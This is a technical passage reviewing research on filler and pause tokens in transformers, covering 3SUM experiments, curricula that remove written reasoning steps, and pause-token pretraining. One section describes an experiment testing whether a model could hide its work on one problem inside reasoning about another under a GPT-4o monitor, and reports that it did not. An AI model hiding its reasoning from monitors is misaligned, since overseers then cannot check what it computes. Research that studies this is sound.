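Because of the causal rule, the positions of 47, 18 and 34 cannot use the offset token, which comes after them. In the immediate-answer condition, only the end of the sequence has access to the offsets, and it has to undo all the shifts and count the pairs at once. In the filler condition, the shifted list appears again after the offset token, with a dot after each tuple. Each position in this copy can undo its own shift in one layer and compare itself with the others in the next. The chain-of-thought condition has the same layout, with the original tuple in place of each dot.

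| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.1% |
| Filler | 93.6% |
| Immediate answer | 78.7% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 63% |

Filler thus recovered about 90% of the gain from a chain of thought. Every model reached 75% within its first epoch, which Pfau and colleagues attribute to patterns in how often each answer occurs. The immediate-answer model therefore learned little of the actual method. Results varied a lot between runs, so the score for each of the three trained conditions is the best of five runs from different random starting points. A typical run may have done worse.

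The filler in this task is mostly a copy of the question. The model probably needs this copy, because it is the first place where the model can combine a tuple with its offset. Without it, the input positions could still prepare for every set of offsets in advance, since there are only ten, and the last position could select the right one. Pfau and colleagues count ten times as many comparisons for this method as for the direct one, which makes it demanding for a small model but not impossible.

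### Unable to solve the task, or unable to learn it?

Pfau and colleagues conclude that transformers without filler lack the capacity to solve the longer 3SUM problems. They argue that the data format was not the obstacle, because the same architecture learned short lists without filler. But longer lists are harder to learn as well as harder to compute. The number of triples grows from 20 at length 6 to 220 at length 12, and the immediate-answer model gets only a single True or False as feedback for each list.

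Several of the paper's results suggest that learning was part of the problem. On lists of length 14, a model with dots also stayed at about 71% when its training data contained dots but no written pair sums. That model had every position it needed, and the same architecture used those positions successfully when the training data included written sums. A model can therefore score around 70% when it is able to express the solution but has not learned it.

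The length-8 experiment supports the same conclusion. Pfau and colleagues report that the baseline trained on a mixture of data did better than a model trained on immediate answers alone. What the architecture can express does not depend on the training data, so the model trained on immediate answers must have been performing below the architecture's limit at that length.

The immediate-answer models trained for five times as many epochs as the models with dots, and their loss curves had levelled off by the end in most cases. The exception was length 8, where Pfau and colleagues think more training would probably have raised the score. Even with the extra epochs, the immediate-answer model at length 12 processed only about half as many positions as the model with dots, because a sequence with dots has more than 150 tokens and one without has about a dozen.

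Pfau and colleagues did not tune the hyperparameters, the settings that control training, for either condition. They used ten times the weight decay in the immediate-answer runs to stop the instability, and did not report whether a milder fix would have produced a better baseline.

The input format also affects the list length at which the gap appears. The model received each tuple as a single vector of zeros and ones, with ten places for each digit and one for each position in the list, so a list of 12 three-digit tuples needs vectors of about 42 numbers. This gives the immediate-answer model only one position per tuple to compute in. It would have several times as many if each digit had its own token. Pfau and colleagues estimate that the same gap would then need lists $\sqrt{2d}$ times as long, where $d$ is the number of digits, or about 29 three-digit tuples instead of 12. They say they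 chose the compact format to save computing power. The threshold of 12 tuples therefore can't be applied to a language model that reads ordinary text.

Pfau and colleagues also tested only one model size, and the theory does not show that 34 million parameters are too few. In *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023) studied Match3, a version of 3SUM in which the model has to say whether each number in a list belongs to a triple that sums to zero. They proved that a single attention layer cannot solve Match3 on long lists unless the layer's size grows almost in proportion to the length of the list. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) contains a similar proof, also for one layer. Pfau and colleagues' model has four layers, but Sanford and colleagues offer only a conjecture for models with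 more than one layer, supported by an informal argument.

They also describe a transformer that does solve Match3. Each layer copies a batch of pairs into the hidden state at every position, and the feed-forward stage checks whether the tuple at that position completes any of those pairs. The next layer discards them and takes another batch.

With three-digit tuples, a pair takes up six numbers, so the hidden state of the model in the experiment, which has 384 numbers, has room for about 63 pairs at a time. By this rough calculation, the 66 pairs in a list of 12 tuples would fit into two layers. This suggests that the hidden states had enough room, but it doesn't prove that the model could have solved the task, because the construction assumes a feed-forward stage big enough to make all the checks at once.

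Some evidence suggests that standard attention struggles with triples. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) compared three designs on Match3, using lists of 16 numbers modulo 64 and models of about 1,000 parameters. Standard attention performed worse than the two designs that compute on triples directly, even with more data and layers. The result fits the explanation given by Pfau and colleagues, but it concerns how well models learn, and the models were about 34,000 times smaller than those Pfau and colleagues used.

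A proof that a model cannot solve a task must hold however the model is trained. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) give such proofs for serial tasks in *Ceiling of a Task*. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy any TC0 circuit can reach, and prove that a transformer without its chain of thought cannot exceed this ceiling, even if filler tokens replace the chain.

Their main example uses a group of 60 rearrangements of five objects. The model has to work out the combined effect of a long sequence of these rearrangements. If composing them lies outside TC0, accuracy on long inputs can be no better than guessing, which is right one time in 60. As predicted, the small transformers that He and colleagues trained solved every length from 8 to 128 with a written chain and fell to chance when the researchers erased it.

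3SUM is in TC0, so no theorem of this kind prevents a transformer that answers immediately from reaching 100% on lists of 12 tuples. A larger model might do it, or the same model with a better training method, such as one that starts with short lists and gradually lengthens them.

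## The supervision a model needs to learn to use filler tokens

Filler dots give a model room to compute but don't indicate what to compute. Pfau and colleagues found that their models learned to use dots on 3SUM only when other training examples wrote out the pair sums. They concluded that language models were unlikely to learn this from ordinary text. Later experiments with other training methods support part of that conclusion.

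### What the loss rewards at each position

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token during training. At each position it adds a penalty, which is larger the less probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j} \log p(s_j \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{j-1}).$$

Here $x$ is the problem and $s_1, s_2, \dots$ are the tokens after it. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce this total. If the model can predict a token without understanding the problem, that token adds almost nothing to the loss, and the model learns almost nothing from it.

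For the 3SUM list A05 B75 C22 D13, the training data could set these targets:

| Training data | Targets between the list and the answer | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| Written pair sums | A 7 C 2 D 1 B 9 D 8 C B | True |
| Dots | 12 dots | True |
| Mixture | Pair sums for half of the lists, dots for the other half | True |

The written pair sums provide dense supervision. When the model reads the first A, the correct next token is a digit of A + B = 70. The data generator keeps one of the two digits at random, so the best possible prediction gives 50% to 7 and 50% to 0, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A model that has not learned to add gives each of the ten digits 10%, for a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. The total loss contains a separate term like this for each pair, so a list of 14 tuples has 91 of them.

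With dots, the model soon learns to predict each next dot perfectly, whatever its hidden states contain. The only informative target is the True or False at the end. The training signal from that target reaches the dots because the answer position attends to them, but it is a single signal for all 91 sums.

The mixture probably works because the model uses the same parameters for both formats. From the written half, it learns to compute each pair's sum at that pair's place in the row. This calculation depends only on the list and the place in the row, so the model can also do it at a position that holds a dot. The dotted half has no written sums to read, so the model has to learn to collect the results from the dots' hidden states at the answer position.

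### Dots alone, and dots with serial chains

Three models were trained on dots without pair sums, each from a different random starting point, and all stayed at about 71% on lists of 14 tuples. Pfau and colleagues equate this score with that of models that answer immediately.

In another experiment, the mixture still included written reasoning, but that reasoning was instance-adaptive. For the list A15 B75 C22 D13, the chain goes through the triples in order and writes out only those whose first digits sum to 0 modulo 10. The first is A, B and C, since 1 + 7 + 2 = 10. The chain copies their digits, adds the second ones (5 + 5 + 2 = 12) and records a 2, which rules the triple out because it isn't 0. The next is B, C and D, whose second digits sum to 10, so the chain records a 0 and the answer is True.

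A different list would put different triples at the same places in the chain. At a dot in the eighth place, where the second triple begins, the model cannot determine which triple belongs there until it has checked the earlier triples.

Pfau and colleagues trained nine models on mixtures of these chains and dots, with lists of 10, 12 or 14 tuples, for 10 epochs instead of the usual 5. Eight of the models were no more accurate with dots than models that answer immediately. The ninth, trained on lists of 10, passed 95%, but it still scored 93.0% with a tenth of the dots, so it made little use of them.

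These runs do not isolate serial order as the cause, because the model also had fewer arithmetic targets to learn from. In the example above, only two of the chain's 14 tokens are sums, and the rest name a triple or copy digits from the list.

Written steps were not enough on their own either. On 2SUM-Transform, a model that answered immediately did worse when half of its training data had written chains than when it trained only on immediate answers.

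### Why ordinary text should not be enough

From these results, Pfau and colleagues argue that language models will have difficulty learning to use filler from the text they usually train on:

1. A dot has no informative target, because the same dots follow every problem.
2. The model therefore has to learn the computation from examples with written steps and carry it over to the dots.
3. It can carry over only steps that do not wait for one another, because it processes the dots in parallel.
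4. The reasoning people write down is mostly serial and instance-adaptive.

A model trained on such text would have to discover a parallel method without seeing an example of one. However, Pfau and colleagues expected language models to start using filler if natural language contains enough parallelizable problems and enough text that solves them in parallel.

There are two objections to this argument. The training signal from the final answer reaches the dots even without written steps, so a model might learn from answers alone if the task were easier or the training longer. The argument also assumes that the model sees written steps and dots in separate examples. A training schedule could instead remove the written steps a few at a time, so that at each stage the model has to learn to do only a few more steps without writing them.

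### Removing the written steps gradually

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, tested both possibilities on GPT-2, a small language model OpenAI released in 2019. Their design, Coconut, adds depth by feeding the top layer's hidden state back in as the next input. For comparison, they trained models with ordinary pause tokens.

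Their curriculum starts with complete written solutions. Each later stage removes the first remaining step and replaces it with extra positions, two per step on GSM8K and one per step on two sets of logic puzzles. The loss covers only the remaining text, so the model has to make up for the missing steps at positions that have no targets. By the last stage, the answer is the only part of the written solution left.

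| Training | GSM8K | ProntoQA (logic) | ProsQA (harder logic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, no extra positions | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Answers only, pause tokens | 16.4% | 77.7% | 75.9% |
| Curriculum, no extra positions | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Curriculum, pause tokens | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |

Pause tokens did not help the models that trained only on answers, which matches Pfau and colleagues' dots-only runs. The ProntoQA result in that row is unreliable because the runs varied by 21 points. Coconut did no better without the curriculum, scoring 14.4% on GSM8K even though its design adds depth. The difficulty of learning from answers alone is therefore not limited to filler tokens.

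The pause model trained with the curriculum scored 7.7 points higher on GSM8K than the model trained on answers alone. The curriculum added 5.1 points without any extra positions, so the pauses account for only about 2.5. On the logic puzzles, the pauses added about a point or less. Hao and colleagues suggest that computing capacity was not the obstacle on those puzzles. The models could carry out most of what they learned from the written steps at the question's own positions.

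Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, had already removed written steps gradually without replacing them. They dropped eight tokens per epoch from the start of the solution until the model answered immediately. With this training, the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, multiplied two nine-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time. When trained only on questions and answers, the same model scored 0% on nine-digit multiplication and 29% on four-digit multiplication.

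The method is fragile. Of two runs on nine-digit multiplication that differed only in random seed, one learned the task and the other failed. On seven-digit numbers, removing 16 tokens per epoch instead of eight kept the model from converging. Removing the solution starting from its end also worked much worse. Deng and colleagues suspect that the model can spread the work of early steps across the whole input, while the last steps depend on earlier ones and must be computed in the few positions before the answer. Filler tokens might provide more positions there, though Deng and colleagues did not test this.

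A mathematical result supports removing written reasoning steps gradually. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove that a transformer with $\log_2 k$ layers can learn $k$-parity, the parity of $k$ particular bits in a string of $n$, in $\log_2 k$ training stages. For 16 relevant bits, that means four layers and four stages. The number of training examples grows polynomially with $n$, as it does for a model that writes out its steps. Learning parity without such steps takes exponentially many examples.

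The results on parity and long multiplication do not contradict Pfau and colleagues' findings. Parity is parallelizable, and the partial products in a multiplication are independent, so the written steps show the model a computation it can do in parallel. The GSM8K results are a better test, because one step in a word problem often needs the result of another. Mistral 7B, an open model about 60 times the size of the smallest GPT-2, scored 38% on GSM8K after training on answers alone, 51% after gradual removal of the written steps, and 68% with written solutions. Gradual removal raised the score of Microsoft's Phi-3 3.8B only from 28% to 31%, compared with 74% with written solutions.

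Most GSM8K problems are serial but short. In the enlarged training set that these studies share, about 80% of the solutions have three steps or fewer. Models with a dozen or more layers can plausibly compute that many dependent steps in a single pass. The premise that serial reasoning cannot teach a model to compute silently is therefore too strong for short chains. It may still hold for the long chains in Pfau and colleagues' experiment, where the models had only four layers.

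### Making the extra positions carry the steps

When a curriculum gradually replaces written steps with extra positions, the model can avoid using those positions. Aichberger and Hochreiter (2026), in *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning*, point out that each remaining written step can still attend to the written steps before it. The model can often predict the next step from those, in which case the extra positions receive little training.

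Their alternative uses memory blocks, each a fixed group of four special tokens that is the same for every question. These are pause tokens in all but name, and training has two stages:

1. The model receives one block for each step of the written solution and has to predict the next step after each block. An attention mask lets it see the question and the blocks so far but hides the other written steps, so it has to reconstruct the solution without reading it. The weight on these targets falls to zero over the stage, starting with the earliest steps.
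2. Training drops the written steps and gives every question eight blocks. The model has to predict the final answer after each block, with more weight on later ones.

The eight blocks contain 32 special tokens and, like other pause tokens, add almost no delay.

| Model | Answers only | Memory blocks | Written chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.4% | 33.6% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23.9% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
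| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.2% | 48.8% | 66.9% |

On GSM8K, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B trained without the first stage rose quickly but levelled off well below that of models trained with it. The same blocks also did much worse with a gradual curriculum like that of Hao and colleagues. Both results suggest direct targets at the extra positions help, even when the steps come from ordinary word problems.

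The answers-only models never trained on written steps, so comparing against them does not show how much the blocks help by adding extra positions. Aichberger and Hochreiter also varied the number and size of the blocks, and accuracy stayed near 43% across a wide range. A few extra positions may therefore be enough, or much of the improvement may come from the model processing the question better.

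A model can also learn from a written solution without predicting its steps. *DART* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) runs the model along two paths, one with the written chain of thought and one with silent tokens in its place. Training pulls the silent path's hidden state at the last word before the answer towards the corresponding state on the written path. This target provides less information than a target for every step but more than a final answer, since a hidden state consists of hundreds of numbers. Jiang and colleagues note that it may miss information in the intermediate tokens. Aichberger and Hochreiter could not reliably reproduce the results and found no public code.

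*SIM-CoT* (2025) groups related methods by whether they supervise the answer, the whole reasoning trajectory or each step, and puts Coconut in the answer group. That label is misleading for Coconut's training curriculum, whose loss also covers the remaining written reasoning steps until the last stage.

All the methods that raised GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8K used written steps somewhere in training:

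| Method | How training uses written steps | Extra positions at test time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens with a curriculum (Hao and colleagues) | Replaces them one at a time | 6 | 24.1% |
| Silent tokens (Jiang and colleagues) | Copies a hidden state from the written path | About 30 | 24.7% |
| Gradual removal (Deng and colleagues) | Deletes them a few tokens at a time | None | 30% |
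| Memory blocks (Aichberger and Hochreiter) | Predicts them after each block | 32 | 33.6% |

The training runs differed in length and other settings, so small gaps between results mean little. Still, a model with no extra positions scored within four points of the best result. It also beat the pause model that Hao and colleagues trained. They suspect that it learned more easily because its training schedule removed the written steps a few tokens at a time instead of a whole step at a time. On these problems, how training handles the written steps seems to matter more than the number of positions.

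In a related method, *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) adds reserved tokens with no prior meaning and trains the model to generate a short sequence of them before it answers. The model chooses these tokens to suit the problem and reads each one back, so they are not filler. But as with filler tokens, the model has to learn to use them, because their vectors start out random.

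Ramji and colleagues also use a written chain of thought and an attention mask to teach a model to use reserved tokens. At first the reserved tokens can attend to the written chain but the answer cannot, so information from the chain can reach the answer only through the reserved tokens. The model then trains without the chain, on sequences it generates from the question alone, and the two phases alternate. Finally, reinforcement learning refines the model's choice of tokens by rewarding good outputs instead of supplying correct ones. The model used up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens than one that reasons in words, with comparable results on mathematics, instruction-following and questions that require combining several facts.

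### Training Qwen3-235B without written steps

Baherwani and colleagues tried to teach a much larger model, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B, to use filler tokens without giving it any intermediate targets. Before any extra training, filler had helped the model only in a narrow range of settings.

Baherwani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples from Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that answers arithmetic problems more accurately with filler. Each example contained a count from 1 to 100 or a row of ellipses, followed by the answer. They tried computing the loss on the whole output and on the answer alone. They also tried training on all the problems and on only those that Opus solved with filler.

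Qwen learned to reproduce the filler and became more accurate, but it was just as accurate without the filler in every version. Baherwani and colleagues had expected this, because Opus does the useful computation in its hidden states, and copying its tokens does not reproduce that computation. The task may also have been too hard for Qwen, which started at about 11% accuracy on these problems and gained nothing from any type of filler.

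They then used reinforcement learning on four-digit multiplication and multi-step arithmetic. The model wrote its own filler and then an answer, and received a reward of 1 if the answer was exactly right and 0 otherwise. Only the answer tokens received a direct training signal, although that signal could flow back through the hidden states at the filler positions.

On multiplication, the model settled on the NATO alphabet ("alpha bravo charlie"), colours and fruits as fillers after about 30 training steps, while on arithmetic its choices were still changing late in training. The fillers it preferred did not necessarily help it. In a 114-step multiplication run, the effect of the NATO alphabet fell from +2.9 points before training to −1.7 after, and counting became the most helpful type, at +2.0.

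In that run, accuracy without filler rose from 42.0% to 66.5%. On a test of 10,000 problems after training, the model scored 73.19% without filler, 73.62% when the experimenters inserted random numbers, and 73.30% when it generated random numbers itself. Both gains over no filler could be due to chance.

Training made it more likely that at least one of eight sampled answers was right, but barely improved the accuracy of a single answer. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that the filler positions let the model explore several candidate answers at once, but more varied sampling would produce the same pattern.

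These results fit the claim that final answers are too weak a signal. But they come from one model trained fairly briefly, and they do not show whether step-by-step targets like those of Aichberger and Hochreiter would work at this scale.

Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether a model could hide work on one question inside its written reasoning about another. Qwen received two GSM8K problems in one prompt and wrote reasoning for each, but only the second answer counted. In one version, GPT-4o read the reasoning about the first problem and lowered the reward if it contained anything relevant to the second.

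Qwen responded by writing empty reasoning for the first problem, and answered 96.5% of the second problems correctly. Deleting the empty text lowered this to 94.4%, but replacing it with a single random token restored the score, so the model needed only some token in that position. In another version, the reward fell as the reasoning about the second problem took up a larger share of the total. Qwen lengthened its reasoning about the first problem without moving any work on the second problem into it.

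Neither reward gave the model much reason to hide its work. Under the monitor, the model could still reason openly about the second problem, and it could satisfy the length penalty by padding.

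## Pretraining language models with a learned pause token

Goyal and colleagues added pause tokens to pretraining about half a year before Pfau and colleagues published their 3SUM results. Their training data contained no targets for what the model should compute at a pause, but a model of about a billion parameters still scored higher with pauses than without on eight of nine standard question sets. This is hard to reconcile with the view that extra positions help only after dense supervision.

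### Inserting pauses into ordinary text

In pretraining, every token is both an input and a target, so the text has no point where a question ends and an answer begins. Goyal and colleagues therefore inserted the pause token at random places. They added about 205 pauses to each 2,048-token sequence, 10% of its length, and then trimmed the sequence back to 2,048 tokens.

They left out the loss wherever the next token was a pause, because they thought that training the model to produce pauses would be a distraction. For a sequence $s_1, s_2, \dots$ that already contains its pauses, the loss is

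$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k \notin S} \log p(s_{k+1} \mid s_1,\dots,s_k), \qquad S = \{k : s_{k+1} \text{ is a pause}\}.$$

For example, random insertion might turn "Ice melts in warm water" into "Ice melts P in warm P P water", where P is the pause token. The probabilities below are invented.

| Position | Token read | Next token | Probability the model gives it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ice | melts | 0.1 | 2.30 |
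| 2 | melts | P | | Skipped |
| 3 | P | in | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 4 | in | warm | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| 5 | warm | P | | Skipped |
| 6 | P | P | | Skipped |
| 7 | P | water | 0.4 | 0.92 |

Here $S$ is {2, 5, 6} and the total loss is 5.52. The model predicts the same four words as in the original sentence, but now predicts "in" and "water" from the hidden states of pauses. The pause at position 6 has no target of its own, so training can affect what the model computes there only because position 7 attends to it.

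With pauses in a tenth of the positions, 200 billion tokens of pretraining contain about 20 billion pauses, and a real word follows roughly 18 billion of them. This gives a much richer training signal than a single True or False after 184 dots. Long runs of pauses must have been very rare, however. If the positions were independent, a run of ten would occur only about 20 times in all of pretraining.

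For fine-tuning, Goyal and colleagues appended a row of 10 or 50 pauses to each question, ignored the model's output until the last pause, and computed the loss on the answer alone. They used the same number of pauses for every question in a task, and normally the same number at test time. Later fine-tuning methods also leave the pauses out of the loss. *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (2026) uses a common notation to describe these methods by where they insert pauses.

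### Four combinations of training

Pauses can enter at pretraining, at fine-tuning, at both or at neither. Goyal and colleagues trained all four versions.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning and testing | What the version is for |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | Baseline |
| Standard | Pauses | Whether an existing model can learn to use pauses from fine-tuning alone |
| Pauses | Standard | Whether pause pretraining improves the model even when it answers without pauses |
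| Pauses | Pauses | The combined effect |

The third version is useful only for distinguishing two explanations for a gain in the fourth. The pauses might help the model while it answers, or pause pretraining might simply produce better parameters, in which case the model would not need pauses when it answers.

The experiments used models of two sizes, a "1B" model with 24 layers and about 1.3 billion parameters, and a smaller one with 12 layers and 136 million. Both were trained on C4, a large collection of English web text, for 200 billion tokens, slightly more than one pass through it. The pauses counted towards that total, so the pause models were trained on about 10% less real text than the standard ones.

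The learning rate and batch size for each task were the ones that worked best for standard training, and the pause versions used the same settings, which favours the baseline. Each score is an average over five fine-tuning runs from the same pretrained model, so the reported spread doesn't include variation between pretraining runs.

### Results on nine tasks

The table gives the 1B model's scores. Where there are two numbers, the first is for 10 pauses and the second for 50. GSM8K is scored by accuracy, the next five tasks by exact match with the reference answer, and the last three by F1, which gives partial credit.

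| Task | No pauses | Pauses in pretraining only | Pauses in fine-tuning only | Pauses in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.5 | 7.7 | 6.9 / 6.5 | 8.5 / 7.7 |
| SQuAD (answers from a passage) | 36.4 | 38.4 | 36.6 / 40.2 | 51.7 / 55.9 |
| CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 26.9 | 27.7 | 28.8 / 28.7 | 34.8 / 32.3 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a long text) | 16.4 | 13.7 | 18.4 / 18.5 | 18.8 / 18.5 |
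| Web Questions (facts) | 13.7 | 15.0 | 9.0 / 12.4 | 13.8 / 16.0 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 / 23.9 | 24.9 / 26.9 |
| CoQA (questions about a text) | 29.9 | 31.1 | 30.7 / 30.3 | 31.3 / 31.6 |
| PhysicalIQA (physical common sense) | 73.3 | 74.1 | 73.9 / 74.0 | 74.1 / 74.2 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 / 37.8 | 37.7 / 37.8 |

Using pause tokens in both pretraining and finetuning beat the baseline on every task except HellaSwag. Goyal and colleagues report an 18-point gain on SQuAD, although the scores in their table give gains of 15.3 points with 10 pauses and 19.5 with 50. The gain on CommonSenseQA was about 8 points. The other six gains are between 0.9 and 3.3 points, and some are no larger than the variation between runs. On Web Questions, for example, the gain was 2.3 points, with standard deviations of 2.1 for the baseline and 1.6 for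 the pause model. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by one point, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.9.

Fine-tuning with pauses after standard pretraining gave mixed results. About five tasks improved, mostly by less than with pause pretraining, while GSM8K and Web Questions got worse. Goyal and colleagues conjecture that standard pretraining makes a model "quick", so it has trouble using a delay introduced only in fine-tuning.

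The model that saw pauses only in pretraining scored just 2 points above the baseline on SQuAD, so most of the gain there depends on having pauses when the model answers. On CoQA and PhysicalIQA, it kept most of the gain without pauses when answering. On LAMBADA, using pauses only in fine-tuning gave a score of 18.5, and adding them in pretraining as well made almost no difference.

The main results use whichever of the two pause counts scored better, so the pause versions get two attempts at each task and the baseline gets one. This selection doesn't explain the large gains. If Goyal and colleagues had used 10 pauses for every task, or 50 for every task, SQuAD would still have gained at least 15 points and CommonSenseQA at least 5. Most of the smaller gains would also have stayed positive, though the gain on Web Questions would have shrunk to 0.1 points with 10 pauses and the gain on GSM8K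 to 0.2 with 50.

The 130M model improved on six tasks. Its GSM8K accuracy was too low to be meaningful, so Goyal and colleagues measured the word overlap between its solutions and the reference solutions, which rose by 3 points. CommonSenseQA scores rose by up to 8 points, as they did for the larger model, but the SQuAD gain disappeared. They had thought a small model might benefit more because it has less capacity. They conjecture that a small model has too few parameters to carry out many different computations at the new positions. They tested only two sizes, so they could not establish a trend.

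### Changing the number, place and kind of tokens

The best number of pauses depended on the task. On GSM8K, going from 10 pauses to 50 lowered accuracy to about the baseline, whereas performance on SQuAD was better with 50. Goyal and colleagues suggest that beyond some number, the pauses overwhelm the attention mechanism.

Goyal and colleagues also took models fine-tuned with 10 pauses and tested them with other numbers of pauses. Performance declined gradually between 5 and 25 pauses, and with 5 it was still above the baseline. For the model trained with pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning, performance collapsed with no pauses, but they report that it behaved reasonably with as few as two. The collapse is weak evidence that the model does useful computation during the pauses, because in fine-tuning it always began its answer from a pause and so never learned to begin from the last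 word of a question. The model trained with pauses only in fine-tuning tolerated changes in their number better, which would make sense if it relied on them less.

Pauses can also help when placed before the question, since they can attend to it in this set-up. With this placement, the model with pauses in both stages beat the baseline on all six tasks compared. Placement made little difference to this model except on SQuAD. It scored 34.5 on CommonSenseQA with pauses before the question and 34.8 with pauses at the end, and 8.0 and 8.5 on GSM8K. For the model with standard pretraining, neither placement was consistently better. Its 10 pauses gave higher scores before the question than at the end on GSM8K (8.0) and CommonSenseQA (31.0), but SQuAD fell to 35.0, below the baseline.

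Goyal and colleagues also gave the standard model 10 or 50 full stops at test time, without training it on them, and found no gain. This agrees with Pfau and colleagues, who expected that a model would not learn to use filler from ordinary text. The result does not show whether the kind of token or the lack of training was responsible, because the full stops had neither a new vector nor any fine-tuning.

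### Why extra positions might help on these tasks

Goyal and colleagues offer a theorem about tasks that need many independent operations followed by one step that combines their results. In their example, a model answers a multiple-choice question by comparing each answer with each piece of evidence. With 5 answers and 8 pieces of evidence, that makes 40 comparisons, but the input would have only 13 positions if each answer and each piece of evidence took up one token.

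The theorem assumes a two-layer transformer in which each position can make one comparison per layer and each hidden state can hold only one token's worth of information. 13 positions can therefore make only 13 comparisons in the first layer, which leaves the second layer to combine them. Adding 27 pauses gives the model 40 positions, one for each comparison. The attention stage must also have enough parameters to direct each position to a different pair. Goyal and colleagues distinguish a model's raw capacity, which its parameters determine, from its "implementation capacity", which the length of the input limits.

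"Think Before You Speak: Training Language Models with Pause Tokens" acknowledges that its argument depends more on its assumptions than on the proof. If a hidden state can hold several results, a deeper model can spread the comparisons over several layers. Four layers would be enough in this example, and the 1B model has 24.

The size of the SQuAD gain is also hard to explain by the number of added positions alone. Goyal and colleagues take 100 tokens as the average prompt length for many of their tasks. Ten pauses would lengthen such a prompt by a tenth, but exact match rose from 36.4 to 51.7. The gain may arise because a pause has no word of its own to represent, so the model can use its hidden state entirely for gathering the answer. London and Kanade suggested something similar for parity. Goyal and colleagues did not examine their models' hidden states, so this remains a guess.

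### Learning without written steps

Pfau and colleagues' 3SUM models needed written pair sums to learn to use their dots, but the 1B model learned to use pauses without any such demonstration. Extra positions can therefore help without dense supervision.

Pauses are probably easier to learn to use in ordinary text than on 3SUM. On 3SUM, computing a few pair sums correctly barely improves the model's guess, so training gets little useful signal until the model has learned most of the method. In ordinary text, using a pause slightly better makes the next word slightly more likely, which lowers the loss immediately. Pretraining repeats this billions of times, on words of every degree of difficulty. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) found a related benefit on a constructed task, in which a model must find a path through a network it has memorised.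 Models trained and tested with pauses after the prompt reached a given accuracy sooner, and more pauses made learning faster still.

The results are consistent with pauses helping a model to find and combine information while doing little for serial arithmetic. The largest gain was on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in the passage. The score on GSM8K, which depends most on working through steps, rose one point from a baseline of 7.5%, and that gain nearly vanished with 50 pauses. The results are therefore not evidence that pause pretraining teaches a model to reason silently.

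The baselines are also low. A model that gets almost two thirds of SQuAD wrong has a lot of room to improve, and a better model might already do whatever the pauses helped this one do. The largest result also depends heavily on the particular model, since there was no SQuAD gain at 130 million parameters. For these reasons, and because each version was pretrained only once, the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

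### Pause pretraining since 2023

Goyal and colleagues named the expense of pretraining as the main obstacle to wider use of their method. The expense also makes their results harder to check, because repeating the experiment requires training at least two models from scratch.

In *Catch Your Breath*, Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with changes at Google DeepMind, using the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma and again training on C4. The repetition was not independent, since Vaishnavh Nagarajan worked on both papers. Galashov and colleagues placed three pauses after every token instead of scattering them at random. The three pauses were distinct tokens, but they shared one position number so that they did not shift the positions of the text around them.

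They also changed the loss, because they saw a problem with the original one. Under the causal rule, a model cannot tell whether a pause is coming. At "warm" in the example above, it has to be ready to predict "water" at once, in case no pause follows, and so may never learn to spread the work over the delay. In their version, the model can choose a reserved output meaning "don't know" at any position except the last pause, which postpones the prediction to the next pause. If $d_i$ is the probability of "don't know" at step $i$ and $t_i$ the probability of the correct word there, the loss for that word is

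$$\ell = -\log \sum_i (1-d_i)\,d_1 d_2 \cdots d_{i-1}\; t_i .$$

Suppose there is one pause, the model assigns the correct word a probability of 0.2 before it and 0.6 after it, and $d_1$ is 0.5. The sum is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.4$, and the loss is 0.92. Raising $d_1$ to 1 would lower the loss to 0.51, so training pushes the model to wait. If the first prediction were better, training would push the model to answer immediately. Every step the model might answer from now has a target, but the target is always the next word rather than an intermediate result.

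Galashov and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Gemma 2B, pretrained from scratch | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No pauses | 12.893 |
| Three pauses per token, loss at the last pause only | 12.500 |
| Three pauses per token, with the "don't know" option | 12.054 |

Pauses lowered perplexity by about 3% with the simpler loss used by Goyal and colleagues, and by 6.5% with the new loss. Both pause models did the same amount of computation, so the additional improvement came from how training used the pauses. This again suggests that the training signal at the extra positions limits how much a model benefits from them.

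The comparison with the model without pauses is less fair, because three pauses per token make every sequence four times as long. The pretraining experiment had no baseline with the same amount of computation. The fine-tuning experiments included one, a model that filled the extra length with real text. On Gemma 2B, this baseline reached 11.953, slightly better than three pauses with the simpler loss (11.983) but worse than three pauses with the new loss (11.657). On a 4-billion-parameter Gemma, both kinds of pause training beat the baseline.

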